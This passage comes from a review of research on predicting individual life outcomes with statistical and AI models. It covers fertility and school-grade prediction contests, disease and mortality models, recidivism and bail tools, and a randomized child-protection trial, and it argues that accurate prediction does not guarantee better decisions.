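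PreFer also shows that the common task method cannot remove a leak that is already in the data. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples partly by the children they have later, so a person's recorded household type in 2020 could reveal a birth in early 2021. When Sivak and colleagues left out the people who might be affected, the best score on the register data fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but another team's fell from 0.50 to 0.36. They caution that the scores may have fallen because these people were easier to predict even without the leak.

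### Why prediction falls short

To find out why the Challenge predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families in the study. They concentrated on children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted, and included some whose grades it had predicted well. From the interviews they arrived at a framework that divides a model's expected squared error into two parts:

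E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

X is the data the model is given about a person, Y is the outcome and f̂(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people with identical data. The second is learning error, the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose that, among children with identical data, half have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. The best prediction for each is 3, which leaves an irreducible error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 adds a learning error of 0.25, for a total of 1.25.

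The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the last input was measured. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for a girl called Bella, but her father died, her mother became depressed, and she got 1.50. A boy called Charles got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 after he spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Other factors were present by age 9 but were not in the data. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. In other cases, the data were too coarse. Hennessey could report only that she was "not very close" to her mother, although the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

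These stories are plausible, but they don't prove what caused the grades. After a surprising result, people can usually find an event that seems to explain it, and some children with predictable grades may have gone through similar events. Lundberg and colleagues tried to limit this problem by having an interviewer who did not know the grades lead each conversation. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, a review by Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026), also describes unexpected life events as a likely cause of unpredictability.

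Large differences within groups can make predictions about individuals poor, even when the groups differ in important ways. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* gives the example of age at death, which differs by about three years between social groups but by more than 25 years within any one group.

Learning error arises because the data include too few people for a model to learn so many patterns. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on about 2,000 children. Adding people would reduce only learning error, while adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal in surveys of this kind, except where the time horizon is very short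 or an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. The second exception fits the high scores for height.

### Whether better data could close the gap

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible" because an error that is irreducible with today's data may disappear when someone measures the right thing. They distinguish error that comes from lack of knowledge, including poor measurement and poor models, from true randomness that no research could remove. Nobody can observe the boundary between the two, so in their view nobody can know how predictable an outcome will become. They suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

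The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a particular task, and say it can fall if the task changes, for instance by adding variables. The two sides differ mainly on whether new data will make most lives predictable. Lundberg and colleagues doubt it will, while Yan and Rahal think it is too early to say.

PreFer offers a way to test this, because doctors know much about the role of chance in having children. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions determine who tries to have a child. Couples who want a child within three years start trying immediately and never change their minds, and people without a partner have no children. Chance determines when a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy succeeds and whose contraception fails. A model given all the information except these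 chance events then provides a ceiling for F1.

The ceiling depends heavily on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. If that share is 1 percent, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the register. If it is 17 percent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceiling falls to 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the register. The true ceiling could be lower, because real couples hesitate, separate and change their plans. It could be higher if genetic or health data can predict some of what the simulation treats as chance.

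On these figures, chance in reproduction explains between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the best survey model's shortfall from a perfect score, but less than a third of the best register model's. The rest could come from missing data, weak methods or other kinds of chance. This supports Yan and Rahal's main point. When a model uses only register data, differences in people's intentions look like irreducible error, but asking people about their intentions in a survey can remove part of that error. A low score in one dataset is therefore weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that such AI "will likely never work".

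But the simulation also suggests that something can be known about the limits. To predict the month in which a couple will conceive, researchers would need biological data on each cycle that they will probably never have, so some of the error is likely to be permanent in practice. For most other outcomes, there is no good way to estimate how much error is permanent. Sivak and colleagues point out that chance in work, health and relationships is much harder to quantify, so it remains unclear how much better data could reduce the error in predicting job loss or eviction.

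## Counterevidence from other outcomes, human judgement and systems in use

Some outcomes are easier to predict than school grades or eviction, and a model with modest accuracy can still do better than the person who would otherwise decide. At least one such model has improved outcomes in a randomized trial. This evidence contradicts the general claim that predictive AI fails, though much of it is consistent with the narrower claim that AI does little better than a simple formula.

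### Disease, death and life events

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model similar in design to chatbots that predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will have next, and when. It was trained on the medical histories, sex, weight, smoking and drinking of about 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British health study. For about 100,000 other volunteers, its average AUC was 0.76, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. These scores come from comparing people of the same sex and similar age, so a model that used only age and sex would score about 0.5.

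The gain looks smaller when the model has to predict which diseases a person will get. Shmatko and colleagues gave it people's records up to age 60 and had it simulate one future for each person. In the first year it got 17 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 12 to 13 percent using age and sex alone, and after 20 years it got less than 14 percent right. The model was about as accurate as the risk scores that doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it was less accurate than a single blood test. Its main advantage is covering many diseases at once.

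Some of the accuracy comes from data leakage. The Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records and volunteers' own reports, but many people lack some of these, and the model learned patterns created by the gaps. It predicted blood poisoning, which hospitals usually diagnose, at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital record as in people without one, though some of that difference reflects real illness. When Shmatko and colleagues applied the model unchanged to 1.9 million Danes, its AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. This suggests that most of its accuracy doesn't depend on quirks of British record-keeping.

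Narayanan did not include disease among the social outcomes whose prediction he called dubious in 2019. The earlier model life2vec is closer to the social prediction he criticised, because its inputs include jobs, income and place of residence as well as diagnoses. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, trained it on Danish register data from 2008 to 2015 and predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. With deaths and survivals weighted equally, its accuracy was 78.8 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for logistic regression and 55.5 percent for life tables, which give average death rates for broad groups. Predicting that everyone will survive would score 50 percent on this measure.

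Savcisens and colleagues say their result challenges the pessimistic conclusions drawn from the Fragile Families Challenge. It is good evidence that a complex model can sometimes beat a simple formula by a wide margin. But a smaller neural network of an older type reached 77.8 percent, so the new design added only one percentage point. In PreFer, a similar model did slightly worse than decision trees with hand-picked variables.

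Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built the newest of these models, *LifeSentence*, from a language model that had already learned from general text how schooling, jobs and illness relate to one another. They trained it further on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a long-running German survey and tested it on 13,000 others. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted the next event, such as a marriage or a new job, and the person's age at the time. It got both right in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for the best of the other models, which combined decision trees. For the type of event alone, the figures were 61.6 and 58.2 percent.

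Most of the advantage is therefore in timing, and the scoring may exaggerate it. A prediction counted only if the age was right to the year, which is a hard test for a model that estimates an average age. But some of the advantage is real, because LifeSentence had a smaller average error when it got the event right, 1.15 years against 1.78.

Many of the events are also easy to predict. The end of military service almost always follows its start. Liu, Xi and colleagues entered a retirement at age 67 for people with no record of retiring early, and a model can learn that rule. Their main comparison doesn't include a simple benchmark, such as guessing the most common next event at each age, so it is hard to tell how much of the 61.6 percent is skill. The result is also hard to compare with a contest that has a fixed horizon, because the next event may be months or decades away.

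Some of the researchers behind the pessimistic results, including Salganik, are pursuing the same idea. In *The Book of Life approach*, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe how they wrote the short biographies that one team used in PreFer. They call the method a proof of concept, with limited evidence so far that it works.

Language models also forecast public events such as elections and wars. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing contest called ForecastBench, reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead, but that on current trends the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Forecasting public events differs from predicting individual lives because forecasters can draw on news coverage and expert opinion, which nobody publishes about whether a particular defendant will miss a court date.

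### Comparisons with human judgment

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online, and each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants in Florida and predicted who would offend again within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137 inputs.

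Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the test had made the task unusually easy for people. Each description listed only five facts, all of them relevant. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, while judges may never find out what happened to the people they release. Nearly half of the defendants offended again, so participants did not have to allow for a rare outcome.

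Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Under conditions like those of the original study, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked about arrests for violent crime, and only 11 percent of the defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people who received feedback 83 percent, and people without feedback 60 percent. These results show that people overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. They don't show that COMPAS could pick out which defendants would be arrested, because predicting that nobody would be arrested is also right 89 percent of the time.

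Ranking people by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues used data on people on probation, 9 percent of whom later went to prison, and gave participants ten additional risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The half of the people on probation that participants ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of those who went to prison, hardly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The figure was 74 percent for rankings based on an existing checklist, the LSI-R, and 80 percent for a logistic regression. Participants and models did about equally well when they had only a few basic facts, but participants mostly failed to make good use of the additional risk factors, which improved the regression's predictions.

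The participants were not judges, who have more experience and see more of each case. But Lin and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies that found statistical methods reliably beat human judgment across a range of outcomes, and they report similar results from several studies of judges and correctional officers. The successful methods in their experiment were a checklist and a logistic regression. Their findings therefore support the simple scoring rules that Narayanan recommended in 2019, and give no reason to prefer complex AI.

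### Bail decisions

The best-known evidence that a complex model can outperform professionals comes from bail hearings in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several hundred thousand cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. They estimated that releasing people according to the model's ranking could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear.

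Researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. Suppose judges jail some people because of something missing from the data, such as their behavior in the courtroom. Those people might have done worse than released defendants with the same recorded data. A researcher who assumes that the two groups are alike will then overestimate how well the model works. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls this the selective labels problem.

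Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided it by comparing lenient and stricter judges, since cases reach judges more or less at random. They began with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They then removed the people the model rated riskiest until the share released matched that of a stricter judge. The remaining defendants failed to appear less often than those the stricter judge released. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, though the headline figures rely partly on such estimates.

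In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what happens when judges overrule a bail algorithm. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

By contrast, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that showing a judge a risk score did not improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight or so facts about criminal history. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have offended or missed court, or released without cash bail someone who would have done neither. Automatically following the score, or a language model available at the time, would probably have made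 the decisions worse.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate. The Wisconsin tool, by contrast, recommended cash bail in about 37 percent of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, required bail in 25 percent. Many of the tool's additional errors came from recommending bail for people who would not have offended. That may reflect where officials set the threshold for bail more than how well the tool ranks defendants. The tool is also a simple points system, and the trial used interim data from one county, so it provides little evidence about how a better model would perform. But it does show that a simulated gain may not appear when a judge is free to ignore the advice.

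### A randomized trial in child protection

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a county in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool that helps social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool uses a form of logistic regression to predict whether the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. Its AUC is 0.76. Even among children with the highest score, just under half enter foster care.

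The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. For about half of the households, chosen at random, workers could see the score when they discussed a report, and they viewed it in at least 73 percent of those cases. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers had used.

Children in households with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The county investigated about the same share of reports in both groups, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate.

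The index result is only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Grimon and Mills had specified the index's six components in advance, but not how they would combine them. They also report a much larger fall, of about 60 percent, in the number of children with the most extreme index values, but they had not planned that analysis. The county is richer and whiter than the country as a whole, and only about 4 percent of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about how such a tool affects Black families elsewhere.

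It is also unclear how much the prediction itself helped. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores, and their notes suggest that the score freed them to think about what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have done worse than letting workers use it as they saw fit.

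The trial is still relevant to *Against Predictive Optimization*, which counts a similar tool from the same developers among its eight flawed systems. The Colorado tool had several of the same flaws, such as predicting foster care instead of maltreatment and not estimating whether an investigation would help. Yet children seem to have been safer when workers had the tool. Such flaws are therefore a reason to test a system, but they don't establish that it does harm.

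### What different studies can show

Results for hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, vary greatly with the system and the study. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose coauthors include Kapoor, Narayanan and Salganik, describes two of these alerts. When outside researchers tested a widely used alert from the software company Epic, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients in hospital. Alarms for a random 18 percent of patients would have caught about 18 percent of the cases, compared with the 33 percent that Epic's alert caught. Deaths fell after another hospital system introduced a different alert.

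The outside test is good evidence that the Epic alert predicted poorly in that hospital. The evidence for the other alert is weaker because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and other changes, such as better treatment or less severely ill patients, could explain some or all of the difference.

Testing a model on holdout data or in a new hospital cannot show that using it is beneficial, because the test doesn't measure what staff do with the predictions. Comparing a model's predictions with people's has the same limit. The most reliable way to learn what would have happened without a system is to decide at random which cases get a prediction. Random assignment of cases to judges can serve a similar purpose, but only under further assumptions.

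Even a trial may not isolate the value of prediction. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Such a program combines predictions with advice, and the advice alone might have produced much of the gain.

### When accurate predictions do not help

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows that a model can predict well but do little good. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of not graduating. But they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation, and Liu, Raji and colleagues describe its effects as weak or null. The study was not a randomized trial, so it cannot rule out a small benefit either. Perdomo and colleagues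 also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts rather than individual students, because the risk of dropping out differs so much between them.

An accurate prediction can fail to help because, as Wang and colleagues point out, prediction is not intervention. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, make this precise for bail. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would be rearrested only if released without bail (a share P), those who would be rearrested only if required to pay it (B), those who would be rearrested either way (H), and those who would not be rearrested in either case. It follows that:

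Risk without bail = P + H

Reduction in risk from requiring bail = P − B

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested without bail, while a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much bail would reduce that likelihood. Suppose that 60 of 100 defendants in one group would be rearrested without bail, and that bail would prevent 5 of those arrests. In another group, 30 of 100 would be rearrested, and bail would prevent 20 of those arrests. Judges who set bail for the group with the higher risk scores would prevent 5 arrests instead of 20, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

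The calculation is hard because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail. In a trial in Utah, Imai and colleagues found that judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment required cash bail against its recommendation in 46 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent among judges who did not see it. The score evidently changed decisions, but that alone doesn't show that it improved them.

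The same reasoning explains how a moderately accurate tool could help in Colorado. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers learned the level of risk from the score and judged where an investigation would make a difference. Using a computer to estimate those differences doesn't guarantee success either. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which a tool estimated which program would help each jobseeker most, but employment caseworkers largely ignored it.

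Liu, Raji and colleagues conclude that developers should design and test predictions as part of a policy, and compare them with what an agency would otherwise use, such as a caseworker's judgment or a simple priority rule. An agency might also achieve more by spending the system's budget on helping more people. Their account is more moderate than that of *AI Snake Oil*. They describe the record of such systems as mixed, with some producing gains and others failing despite good accuracy.
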